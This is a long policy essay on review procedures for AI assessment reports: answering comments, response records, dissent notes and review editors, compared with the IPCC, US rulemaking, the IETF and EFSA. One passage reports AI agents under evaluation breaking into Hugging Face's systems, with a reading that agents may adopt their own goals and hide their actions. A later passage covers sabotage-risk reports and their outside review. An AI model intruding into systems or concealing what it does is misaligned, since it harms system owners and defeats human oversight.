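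The proposal also had rules for the experts, which are more useful to the panel now. Each working group would agree its reports by consensus. The main committee could approve those reports by a two-thirds vote, but would need consensus for the annual report. The committee and the working groups would be expected to include every credible position. Working groups would publish preliminary drafts of their reports and finalise them after consulting the main committee. The panel could adopt all these rules without asking governments, and doing so would meet much of what Tucker and colleagues want on minority views.

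### Plans for 2027

In the preliminary report, the panel promises close engagement with the scientific community and "structured consultations", which sounds more formal than the informal consultation in the resolution. The two concrete steps listed underneath are to publish thematic briefs and to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes. Neither would show a draft to outside experts, and the panel gives no dates, no criteria for choosing whom to consult and no commitment to reply.

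The first brief followed within three months. It examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. In UN usage, that label normally means that editors haven't finished with the text, not that comments are invited. The press release doesn't mention any outside review.

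Oweke had expected briefs to get less scrutiny than annual reports. This brief deals with one of the most disputed questions in the field, so lighter scrutiny is harder to accept than it would be for a short update on a minor subject. The panel offers two readings of the incident. One is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which it calls graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The press release then describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". Some specialists would surely accept the first reading and dispute the second, and the release doesn't indicate whether any panel members did.

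The next annual report is due earlier than the last one because the panel has to present its findings at the second Global Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). One eight-week review round would still fit. If the panel sent out a draft at the start of February, comments would be in by the end of March, leaving about a month to revise the text and answer them. The panel could easily find reviewers among the more than 2,500 people who applied for a seat and didn't get one. The IPCC already invites its unsuccessful nominees to review.

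If the panel doesn't set up a review round itself, governments will have a chance to require one in September 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

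## Whose objections must be answered?

The International AI Safety Report, which had roughly 175 reviewers in 2026, has to decide which of them to answer. The UN panel would face the same decision if it invited its 2,500 unsuccessful applicants to review a draft. A duty to answer can cover everyone who comments, only certain people, or only certain comments. For AI reports, the best option is to require answers to certain comments, as long as anyone with something to add can comment and the authors aren't the only ones deciding which comments qualify.

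### Answering everyone

The IPCC promises to answer every comment, so authors don't have to decide whether a comment deserves a reply. The authors who wrote about glaciers had to respond even to David Saltz's seven-word comment.

At five minutes each, answering the 32,000 comments on the first draft of the IPCC's cities report would take about 2,700 hours. The AI report is much smaller. If each of its reviewers in 2026 had sent 20 comments, five-minute replies would have taken about 290 hours, or ten hours for each of some 30 writers. A yearly report has time for that, so unless reviewers sent far more than 20 comments each, the need for speed is a poor reason to send no replies.

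The glacier case showed how the rule fails when authors are careless, because "More references added" counts as an answer. The rule also lets anybody use up the authors' time. One person with a language model can produce a hundred plausible comments in an afternoon, and the authors would have to answer every one.

### Answering certain people

The AI report's 2024 rules come closest to this approach, though they offer government nominees a dissent note but no written reply. A full version would require the writers to answer every nominee and senior adviser, of whom there were 56 in 2026.

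The writers would know in advance how much work they had, and no campaign could add to it. Governments would know that somebody had to deal with their objections, which might give them a reason to stay involved. But a reviewer's rank is a poor guide to whether they have found a mistake. Saltz and Hayley Fowler, who made the two most useful comments on the glacier passage, were ordinary expert reviewers.

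An outsider could ask a nominee to relay an objection, but many nominees work for ministries and may not want to use their influence on a stranger's minor point. The rule would also have excluded the companies and outside specialists who reviewed the 2026 report, some of whom presumably knew their subject better than anyone on the panel.

### Answering certain comments: the American test

When a US federal agency wants to make a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone and explains its final decision. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out this "notice and comment" procedure. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that nothing in the Act exactly requires agencies to respond to comments, a duty that the courts developed.

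The leading case is *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1977. The Commission had restricted the films and sports that cable companies could sell to subscribers, because it feared they would outbid free television for them. The court struck down the restrictions. It held that the chance to comment is "meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points raised by the public", and put its test for "significant" in a footnote. A comment needs an answer if:

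- it raises a point that, if true, is relevant to the agency's decision;
- adopting it would require a change in the proposed rule; and
- it gives a factual or policy basis and is not pure speculation.

Under this test, it doesn't matter who sent an objection. The Justice Department had told the Commission that broadcasters probably enjoyed monopoly profits, which suggested they could afford to pay more for programmes. The court faulted the Commission for never considering this, but found another of the department's arguments too weak to require a rebuttal.

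The test saves work and directs it towards comments that could change the result, but people disagree about which comments pass. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five justices temporarily blocked a plan to reduce air pollution drifting out of 23 states. They thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the plan would still be cost-effective if some states dropped out, as 12 later did. The agency had written nearly 1,100 pages of responses to comments and added a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained, but the majority wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The four dissenters replied that the closest comment on this point was one vague sentence about something else and probably needed no answer.

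An agency that can't predict which sentence a court will pick out has a reason to answer everything at length. Commenters who may later sue also have a reason to be vague. *SCOTUS Scrutiny and the Future of Public Commenting*, by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental policy, predicts longer comments with less evidence.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how the system works in practice, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years. The researchers could link about 18% of comments to an agency response, but nearly three-quarters of the comments went to one agency, the Federal Communications Commission, and many were copies from organised campaigns. Once they grouped near-identical comments, 27% to 87% of the groups had a response, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with a quarter of the comments they answered, partly agreed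 with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

Answering an objection often doesn't change the text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court. AI reports face no such court review, which removes the reason for defensive citations but also the main reason American agencies take the duty to answer comments seriously.

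### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no fixed membership and so can't easily hold votes. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every technical objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all.

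Suppose a hundred participants approve a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. If the group examines the warning and decides for good reasons that the benefits outweigh the problem, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the five still object. The group owes them an explanation, and they can appeal. An objection needs an answer even if the person who raised it has left the group.

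Conversely, an objection doesn't have to block rough consensus just because many people support it. Resnick imagines an engineer who loses an argument and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support. The chair asks each of them whether they have any new information. None does, so the chair can still find rough consensus against them.

The IETF's approach protects a lone expert better than the American system does. If an American agency ignores a comment, the commenter has to sue after the rule is final, while an unanswered objection at the IETF is supposed to hold up the decision. This requires a lot of discussion and relies heavily on the chair, who must judge whether the group has really dealt with a point. Engineers can also build a protocol to see whether it works, but nobody can test a forecast for 2030 that way.

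Resnick describes an ideal and admits that many IETF practices fall short of it. He warns about people who give up out of fatigue, and about "horse-trading", in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals and leave both problems in the text. The UN panel's members may have answered every objection as they negotiated, or worn some colleagues down, and outsiders can't tell which.

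### One objection under three rules

The following example is invented. A draft AI report forecasts with high confidence that by the end of 2028, AI agents will complete software projects that take a skilled programmer six months. A reviewer at a university in Nairobi points out that the forecast extends a trend measured on tasks a computer can grade. Another chapter of the draft reports that agents do much worse when nobody has defined success in advance. The reviewer concludes that the confidence is too high unless the forecast is limited to projects a computer can grade.

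If the writers must answer everyone, the reviewer gets a reply, but it could be just "wording revised". If they must answer only nominees and advisers, the reviewer gets no reply unless a nominee takes up the point. If the rule depends on what a comment says rather than who made it, the writers must answer this objection because it exposes a contradiction and affects a main finding. They could narrow the forecast, lower their confidence, or show that the trend also holds for projects that are hard to grade. They don't have to persuade the reviewer, but by Resnick's standard, praise from a hundred other reviewers wouldn't excuse them from replying.

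The results change with the sender and the wording:

| Version of the invented objection | Answer everyone | Answer certain people | Answer certain comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nairobi reviewer's, as above | A reply | No reply | A reply |
| A government nominee writes only "This seems too fast" | A reply | A reply | No reply |
| A campaign sends 400 copies of the Nairobi text | 400 replies, unless the writers group them | No reply | One reply |

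The nominee may be right, since an experienced person's hunch about a forecast can be useful. But the writers can't do much with it until the nominee gives a reason, so it would be sensible to ask for one.

### Five hard cases

Suppose an AI developer tells the writers that its unpublished tests show a lower risk than the draft does. The developer may be the only reviewer with the facts, but it also profits if the writers believe it. The American test handles this case fairly well because it doesn't require writers to answer a claim whose basis is undisclosed. They can ask for the data and leave the text unchanged until they get it. If the developer shows them the data in confidence, they should tell readers that the evidence is private and who supplied it.

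A reviewer's conflict of interest is a reason to check their comment, but ignoring the comment would lose corrections that only the reviewer's company can make. Reviewers should declare their employer, their funding and any ties to the writing team.

A rule that rewards evidence wouldn't necessarily favour industry. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. But companies can also influence policy in other ways, including through lobbying and the press.

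A rule about which people must be answered gives a government defending its own industry a reply whether or not it has evidence, while a rule about which comments must be answered treats it like any other reviewer, as the court in *Home Box Office* treated the Justice Department. Writers who don't reply to a government may get less cooperation later. Only about 30 countries have nominees, so the writers could answer all of them with little effort, and "you have given no evidence for this" is a fair answer.

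Some critics reject the report's framing. Authors tend to rule their objections out of scope, and at the IPCC they often can, because governments approve the outline. American law is more favorable to such critics. The Commission had asked how cable could supplement free television without harming it, and the court called that an "artificial narrowing" of the problem because nobody had justified treating cable as only a supplement. By that standard, Ciarán Seoighe's complaint that the interim AI report left out human rights assessments deserved a reply. The writers could answer such an objection once, where they explain the report's scope, and refer later critics to that passage.

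The IETF's principle that one person with a good point is enough to require an answer helps most when an expert comes from a country with few reviewers. A rule that required citations could exclude this expert, because the relevant evidence may be unpublished or in a language the writers don't read. Individuals in Tran and colleagues' sample cited 38% fewer sources than businesses did at the same length. The rule should therefore require a basis for the objection, which could be local data, direct experience or a citation.

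A rule requiring replies to significant comments would cover an adviser who disagrees with the Chair, but the Chair would presumably decide which comments were significant, including those that criticised his own judgement. The AI report's rules provide no appeal. An IETF chair has similar discretion, but an objector can appeal, and a technical error is always valid grounds.

### Campaigns and machine-written comments

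Large comment campaigns are less common than their publicity suggests. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) find that federal proposals rarely draw 100,000 comments on the government's main website, and they note that the law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. As former federal officials who read and answered public comments, they warn that a huge total can hide the few useful ones.

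Comment totals on Regulations.gov were unreliable until recently. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a form that asked commenters how many people they represented, accepted any answer up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad tested it on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

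Evidence on how many comments language models write is still limited. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which discloses that an AI model wrote it, reports that a detection tool classified 131 of 144 comments in two sets of Federal Communications Commission filings as entirely human-written and two as entirely machine-written. Most of these comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so they are weak evidence about mass campaigns. In June, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules often used AI, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen out such comments.

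Screening comments with AI-text detectors would be a mistake for a scientific report. Pew Research Center notes that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents, though they are more useful for estimating trends across large collections. Screening would also penalize people who use a language model to improve their English. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models made public comments significantly easier to write, but warns that the technology could also widen existing inequalities.

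Labeling comments is a milder option. H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have agencies label mass comments and adopt policies on computer-generated ones.

The content of machine-written comments is a better guide to handling them. Spangher and colleagues had five models comment on 558 sets of real proposals and compared their comments with those people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human one. The models commented on 78–99% of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46% for people. One of the models, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people, and more than half of its arguments were about procedure.

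Comments like these are a nuisance under a rule to answer everyone, because the writers must respond to mild, reasonable points on nearly every page. Most would fail a test that requires a specific basis. However, the newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may well write sharper comments. If a machine-written comment exposes a real contradiction, the writers should answer it, for the same reason that an IETF group must answer an objection from someone who has left the room.

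AI reports have mostly avoided this problem by choosing their reviewers. If they open registration, they can group duplicate comments and answer each distinct point once, however many reviewers raise it.

### Letting AI sort the comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The British government has built a tool called Consult, which groups responses by theme. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) summarises an official release about using Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. The tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

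Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular, so those figures don't show that the tool sorts better than people do. The 55% is more revealing, because if two groups of experts often disagree about the theme of a comment, there may be no single correct answer to score a machine against. *When Models Disagree* (2026) addresses this problem. It argues that one accuracy score can hide contested choices about categories, and proposes running several models and having people look at where the models differ.

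An earlier trial in Scotland covered more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that experts who also read the responses by hand agreed with most of the tool's choices, and that the differences barely affected the ranking of themes. This result is reassuring for a government that wants to know what most people care about, but a scientific review needs to find a single comment that proves a paragraph wrong. A tool could miss that comment without changing the ranking.

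Missed comments are therefore the error to measure. Spangher and colleagues tested their system on a 2017 proceeding in which the Commission had cited individual comments by number. The system missed 12% of 1,200 known links between comments and responses. An earlier stage of the system scored 0.69 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false matches and missed ones. For six agencies with few test examples, it scored below 0.1. People who checked 550 of the system's labels found 95% correct, but such a check can't reveal many of the links the system missed.

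For an AI report, such tools could merge duplicate comments and flag those that seem to contradict the draft. If the tools were also used to decide which comments needed no reply, a person should read a random sample of the rejected ones, or all of them if there are only a few thousand.

Machine-written replies are more worrying. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warning that courts may overturn rules made with AI. In 2007 the glacier authors wrote "Missed to clarify this one", so any reader could see that they hadn't fixed the problem. A language model would have produced a courteous paragraph, and the IAC might have had a harder time seeing that nobody had thought about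 the comment. Writers can let a model draft a reply, but one of them should read the objection first and sign the answer.

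## How should answers and remaining disagreement be recorded?

Outsiders can judge whether authors treated an objection fairly only if somebody kept and published a record. The records that help are the response record, the archived drafts, the review editor's closing statement and the dissent note.

| Record | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Response record | Who objected, to which passage, and how the authors replied | Arguments in meetings; any comments missing from the list |
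| Archived drafts | Which words changed, and in which draft | Why they changed |
| Editor's closing statement | Whether someone outside the writing team was satisfied | How many replies the editor read; what the editor settled in private |
| Dissent note | Who still disagrees, and about what | Objections from people who gave up or had no right to a note |

The IPCC's fact sheet on review (2024) lists the response record and the drafts among the material the IPCC publishes, but not the review editors' reports to governments. The International AI Safety Report has printed dissent notes once, in 2024. The UN panel has published none of the four records.

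Readers can use archived drafts to see what changed after expert review. In the sixth assessment, according to the same fact sheet, authors could cite papers that journals had accepted as late as one to three months before the final draft was complete. Some passages may therefore rest on studies that no expert reviewer had a chance to consider. Readers can find those passages by comparing the second order draft with the published chapter, and can check complaints like McKitrick's about a paragraph that authors added after review had closed.

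### Two replies from the sixth assessment

Leonardo Barreto of the Austrian Energy Agency reviewed the first draft of the energy chapter in the IPCC Working Group III volume on limiting climate change. He thought it dealt too briefly with several technologies, including ocean energy, waste-to-energy plants, solar thermal power and heat storage. According to the chapter's response record, the authors rejected part of the comment because they had little space and didn't think ocean energy or waste-to-energy deserved as much as solar, wind or nuclear power. They accepted the rest and promised to cover solar thermal power and heat storage in section 6.4.

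Even if Barreto disliked this answer, he could check section 6.4 for the two additions. He could also dispute the authors' ranking of technologies, though this was harder because they cited no evidence for it, only their own "perceptions" of what each technology might contribute.

Carl Schleussner of Climate Analytics, a climate research institute, commented on the second draft of Chapter 3, which covers long-term paths for emissions. The draft gave dates by which each region would reach net-zero emissions. Schleussner objected that the dates came from models that optimize for the world as a whole. He wrote that showing Latin America at net zero before the rich countries was extremely unrealistic and contrary to the Paris Agreement. He named three studies and suggested another way to present the results. In the IPCC's record, the authors replied, "Noted. The text has been substantially revised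 in response to reviewer comments."

The chapter's authors gave the same reply to 25 of the first 26 comments in the file. That reply went both to a reviewer who had noticed that the name "van Ruijven" sometimes had a capital V and to the Australian government, which wanted a fuller account of the models' limitations and listed three studies to start from. The exception was a German reviewer who called the chapter "IPCC work at its best", whom they thanked.

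These 26 comments concern the whole chapter, so they are harder to answer than a remark about one line. Every comment has a response, as the IPCC promises. The authors may have acted on many of these 26, but readers can't tell which.

### What makes a reply checkable

A reader can check a reply if the authors give their decision, their reason, the evidence for that reason and where they changed the text. The entries below all come from reviews of Working Group III's drafts.

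| Comment | Decision | Reason | Evidence | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto: cover more energy technologies | Part rejected, part accepted | Limited space; smaller likely role | None | Section 6.4 |
| Helman: say more about the spread of nuclear weapons | Rejected | The authors lack the expertise | None needed | No change |
| Begum: give costs and benefits in money | "Accepted" | None | None | None |
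| Kheshgi: assess whether a very high-emissions pathway is realistic | "Noted" | None | None | Box 3.3 |
| Schleussner: don't present regional net-zero dates | "Noted" | None | None | None |

Authors don't need to supply all four every time. The place matters most for an accepted comment, because readers can check it, while the reason and the evidence matter most for a rejected one. This limits the extra work, since adding a section number takes a few seconds while the author still has the page open.

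Rawshan Ara Begum, of the National University of Malaysia, asked for the energy chapter to include examples of costs and benefits in monetary terms, and the authors replied only "Accepted". Because the reply didn't give the location of any change, she would have had to search the next version of the chapter, whose first draft ran to 175 pages, to find out whether they had added the examples. She had also sent the comment twice, and the second time the authors referred her to their first answer.

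Daniel Helman, of the College of Micronesia, got a more useful answer, even though the authors turned him down. They agreed that the link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons was important but didn't believe they had the expertise to address it in detail. A government planning its first reactor would want to know why the chapter doesn't cover that link in detail.

A reply can also give a decision and cite a section without addressing the comment. Maria Malene Kvalevåg of the Norwegian Environment Agency wrote that the energy chapter hardly covered the circular economy (the reuse of materials), although the report's scoping document had listed it. The authors marked her comment "Taken into account" and replied that section 6.4 now considered a broad set of feasibility issues, but they didn't mention the circular economy.

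In other cases, reviewers asked for opposite things and got the same answer. The Paris Agreement commits countries to hold warming "well below" 2°C, and the first draft used the phrase as a label for a group of scenarios. Andreas Fischlin, a vice-chair of Working Group II, insisted that the report drop the label because governments had never agreed what the phrase meant. Dennis van Berkel, from the Netherlands, argued that the phrase had to mean a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C. In the IPCC's record for the report as a whole, the authors told both men that they had "fine-tuned" the labels and added likelihoods "as part of the approval process", so neither could tell whose argument had influenced the changes.

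The mention of the approval process also shows that someone finished writing these replies to first-draft comments after governments had begun to approve the summary. A record completed that late may describe the final text rather than what the authors thought about the comment when they revised the draft. A date on each reply would help readers tell which it describes.

The chapter records list the reviewers' employers, but the record for the whole report leaves them out. An AI report should always list employers, since some of its reviewers work for the companies it discusses.

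A checkable reply to the invented objection from Nairobi in the previous section could be very short: "Accepted in part. The forecast now covers only projects that a computer can grade, because agents do much worse on the others (see the studies in section 2.4). Changed in section 1.3, second paragraph." A busy writer could produce this in about the time it takes to write a polite but uninformative paragraph.

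The duty to answer every comment also covers trivial ones. In the IPCC's record for Chapter 1, one comment consists of a smiley face, and the authors answered "Noted".

Even a record with many thin replies is useful to researchers. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, used governments' comments on the draft of Working Group III's summary to argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report. Nobody could do the same study of the International AI Safety Report, because its nominees' comments are unpublished.

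### Comments that may be missing

Outsiders can rarely check whether a response record is complete. A dispute over the first draft of Working Group III's Chapter 3 shows why that matters.

Simon Robertson was a lead author of the chapter and became a fierce critic of it. In *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, an article in *Royal Society Open Science*, Robertson (2025) attacked the IPCC's reliance on integrated assessment models, which are large computer models that combine economics, energy and climate and are used to work out how the world could limit warming. He accused the IPCC of using them without requiring the modellers to publish their input data. In support, he cited review comments by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of Working Group III, which he described as publicly available. By his account, she had criticised the chapter for centring on these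 models and for making too little use of its lead authors from other disciplines.

In a July 2026 addendum to the article posted to an online research group, Robertson (2026) alleged that her comments were missing from the record on the IPCC's website, and called the public version "selectively altered". He uploaded a spreadsheet that contained her comments and the chapter team's responses. He wrote that he had taken it from the IPCC's internal document system while he was a lead author. He also uploaded a copy of the public file, which he had downloaded in January.

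The IPCC doesn't appear to have replied publicly, so this remains one man's allegation, and he is involved in a long dispute. *An Open Letter* (Robertson, 2022) had already challenged the Working Group's co-chairs over scientific integrity and the use of these models. His article also described the comments as public ten months before he announced that they weren't. He had probably been working from his own copy and hadn't checked the website.

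If the comments are missing, the IPCC could have lost them by accident, Ürge-Vorsatz could have withdrawn them, or someone could have removed them. A general policy of leaving out comments by the IPCC's own officers seems unlikely, because several of the published files include comments by Fischlin, and the file for Chapter 2 includes a favorable one by Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III. Much of this would be clearer if Ürge-Vorsatz confirmed whether she submitted the comments and the IPCC explained what it did with them.

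The public file Robertson downloaded was marked version 1.6, which suggests that the IPCC had revised it several times. A list of the changes between versions would have answered his question or given him better evidence. An AI report could prevent this kind of dispute by sending every reviewer a numbered receipt for their comments and publishing the total received beside the total in the record. This would take about an afternoon for a report with fewer than 200 reviewers.

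### How minority opinions work in food safety

Dissent notes are an established practice at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food for the European Union. Its scientific panels have 15 to 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity, so the panels resemble the UN panel on AI more than an IPCC chapter team. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires them to decide by majority and to record minority opinions.

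The details are in EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020). Take a panel of 20 in which one member thinks that a draft opinion understates a risk. At least two-thirds of the panel must attend the vote, and 11 votes are enough to adopt the draft. The member who disagrees can't stop that. But the published opinion must include a minority opinion if the member writes one, and the member has to meet several conditions:

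- present and explain it no later than the meeting at which the panel is due to adopt the draft;
- identify the part of the draft it concerns;
- give supporting arguments;
- sign it.

The panel then has to discuss the objection. This is fair because the majority can't suppress it and the dissenter has to make it specific.

In 2010 an EFSA panel reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and in the linings of food cans, and kept the safe daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member dissented and wanted the panel to call the limit temporary, because some recent studies had raised doubts about effects at lower doses. EFSA published the dissent with the opinion, so regulators who read it at the time knew about those doubts. EFSA lowered the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015 and labeled it temporary, then cut it by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. Later panels had newer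 studies, so these cuts don't prove that the majority was wrong in 2010.

An AI report shouldn't copy EFSA's rule that a minority opinion goes into the published opinion while the panel's comments on it go into the minutes. EFSA posts the minutes online, but someone who reads only the opinion sees the objection without the panel's answer. Except for minority opinions, what individual members say or write during deliberations is confidential, so a member who has serious doubts but would rather not sign a dissent may leave no public record of them.

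EFSA is more open about comments from outsiders. When it consults the public on a draft, it must publish all the comments and a report on how it responded to the points they raise. That format would suit an AI report that groups duplicate comments, and readers could still see whether the authors had skipped an issue.

### Governments' differing views at the IPCC

Under the Principles Governing IPCC Work, governments must do their best to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, those who disagree explain their views, and the IPCC records them on request. Views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go in the document concerned, and views on policy or procedure go in the report of the meeting.

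This separation would have helped the International AI Safety Report in 2024. In one note, the Irish nominee asked for more on regulation, which is close to policy, and on missing evidence about human rights, which is a scientific matter. Under a rule like the IPCC's, the secretariat could have separated these requests. But someone has to sort the comments, and a government with an industry to protect will usually present its concern as doubt about the evidence.

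EFSA handles that problem better by requiring arguments about a specific passage. A self-interested government could still meet this requirement, but readers could then assess its arguments.

The IPCC gives governments the right to have their disagreement recorded, while a dissenting lead author depends on colleagues to record the view in the chapter. EFSA gives this right to the experts who vote. An AI report whose purpose is to assess science should give it to its writers and senior advisers as well as to government nominees.

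### When a note becomes a veto

A government can use the threat of a dissent note to change a report's text, even though the note is supposed to leave the text unchanged. It can tell the writers that it will add a note unless they soften a sentence, and writers who want the report to look united may agree. No note is then published, so readers don't learn that there was a stronger sentence or that anyone objected to it. An archived draft would at least show that the sentence had changed.

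The threat of a dissenting note is powerful mainly because such notes are rare. One note from a large country in an otherwise unanimous report would be news whatever its merits. If every edition had five or six, from scientists as well as officials, another would matter less, and the writers could more easily tell an objector to go ahead and write one. Judges publish dissents all the time, and few people think a ruling has failed because of one.

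More notes would also have drawbacks. Officials might use them to show ministers at home that they had defended the national position, and a chapter with thirty such notes would read like the minutes of a negotiation. EFSA's experience offers limited reassurance, because its members represent only themselves, while many of the AI report's nominees are officials.

On balance, the notes are worth having if they meet EFSA's conditions and two more. The writers should limit the length of each note, perhaps to 150 words, and print their reply directly underneath. Readers could then see when a note is weak. Ciarán Seoighe's complaint that the interim report was too negative, which went unanswered, would also have received a reply.

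### Open or confidential?

The InterAcademy Council relied on the IPCC's published record in 2010 but kept its own draft and review procedure confidential "to protect the integrity of the deliberative process". It named its 12 reviewers and two monitors, but readers have to take the monitors' word that the committee dealt properly with the comments.

The case for confidentiality is that people are franker in private. A young researcher may not want to tell a famous one, on the permanent public record, that a paragraph is wrong. Employees of AI companies may need permission to comment if their names will appear.

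The IPCC's records suggest that publishing reviewers' names deters criticism less than one might fear. Schleussner wrote under his own name that the regional net-zero dates were "just outright dangerous to present to policy makers". A reviewer from the oil company Saudi Aramco complained, also by name, that Chapter 3 gave too much attention to studies with low estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. We can't tell from the records how many people kept quiet. A reasonable compromise is to publish names by default but let a reviewer ask to appear as, say, "researcher at an AI developer", with the secretariat keeping the name on file.

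The IPCC keeps its drafts closed because unfinished text may not meet its standards, but a registered reviewer still posted Working Group I's second order draft online in December 2012. Publishing the drafts after the finished report is out adds little to the risk from leaks, because readers can then consult the finished text.

AI reports have a harder problem, because some comments may never be safe to publish. A reviewer might explain that a draft understates biological risk by describing the exact step at which a model helped. A company might support a correction with test results that would help its competitors. A few such comments would not justify withholding the whole response record. EFSA also handles companies' confidential data, and it publishes its opinions in full except for the confidential parts.

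An AI report could do the same for each comment. The public entry would identify the disputed passage, give the writers' decision, and explain in general terms why the rest is missing. For the biological example, it might read: "A reviewer argued that the estimate was too low. We raised it. We have withheld the details because they could help an attacker." Readers couldn't check the evidence, but they would know about the dispute and how it was resolved. The company shouldn't decide alone what counts as secret, because people inside it can find it hard to tell embarrassing results from commercially valuable ones.

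### An outside review of a developer's risk report

Readers may accept gaps in a record more easily if an outsider has seen what is missing and can disagree in public. The AI developer Anthropic has tried this with its reports on sabotage risk, the danger that its models will take harmful actions of their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these, appeared with an internal review and an independent review by METR, the evaluation group whose work the UN panel cited. METR (2025) received drafts both with and without the public version's redactions, as well as other materials.

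METR (2026) again had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR received one version on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and reviewed each separately. It published both reviews, described the redactions, and included an appendix on the process and the differences between the reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticised the reasoning in several places and set out its main disagreement under a separate heading. It promised another review if the public version of the report contained changes that materially affected its opinions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of part of another Anthropic risk report in the same way.

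METR recommends that readers use its review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because if a reviewer publishes only an opinion of the corrected text, nobody can tell what the review achieved. Keeping both versions partly serves as a response record, although readers learn about the changes from METR's account rather than from Anthropic's answer to each criticism.

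The arrangement depends on the developer, which decides whether to invite a reviewer and what to share. It also suits a single company's document better than an international report that many companies review. But an international report should have to withhold only a few comments, so one or two outside experts could read them and the writers' replies in full, then publish a signed opinion on whether the replies were adequate, including any disagreement.

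## What powers should a review editor for AI reports have?

An outside expert who reads the writers' replies to review comments and publishes a signed opinion on them is already doing part of a review editor's job. For the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, the editor should also be able to send back replies that don't address the comment and delay publication by a few days, but not block a report permanently. Someone other than the people running the report should choose the editor, and that choice matters more as the editor's powers grow.

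### From advice to a veto

The invented reviewer in Nairobi objects that another chapter undercuts the draft's confident forecast about AI agents. The writers might reply "Noted" and leave the forecast unchanged.

An editor who can only advise can tell the writers that their reply to a reviewer is poor, but they can ignore the advice without anyone outside the writing team knowing. IPCC review editors have little more power than this until they send their final report to governments. Advice would probably have been enough for the glacier passage, where the authors were careless rather than stubborn. An editor could still abuse an advisory role by privately pushing a favourite theory or a friend's paper, which would also leave no record.

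An editor who can require a written answer can return a reply such as "Noted" to the writers. They then have to give a decision and a reason, but they still control the forecast. The Chair of the AI report would need to be able to overrule the editor's requests, because he has the last word on content and two people can argue indefinitely about whether a reason is good enough. He should have to do so in writing, so that the response record shows his ruling next to the editor's request. The likely abuse is that an editor harasses the writers by repeatedly returning replies on findings the editor dislikes. A limit of one return per comment would stop most of that.

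A stronger power would let the review editor publish a statement of what is unresolved at the front of the report. For example, the editor might write that the writers haven't explained how a forecast fits the evidence in another chapter. Nobody should be able to override the statement, since readers couldn't trust one that the Chair had edited, but the Chair can print a reply. Because the secretariat controls the website, the rules should also let the editor publish the statement elsewhere if the secretariat omits or removes it.

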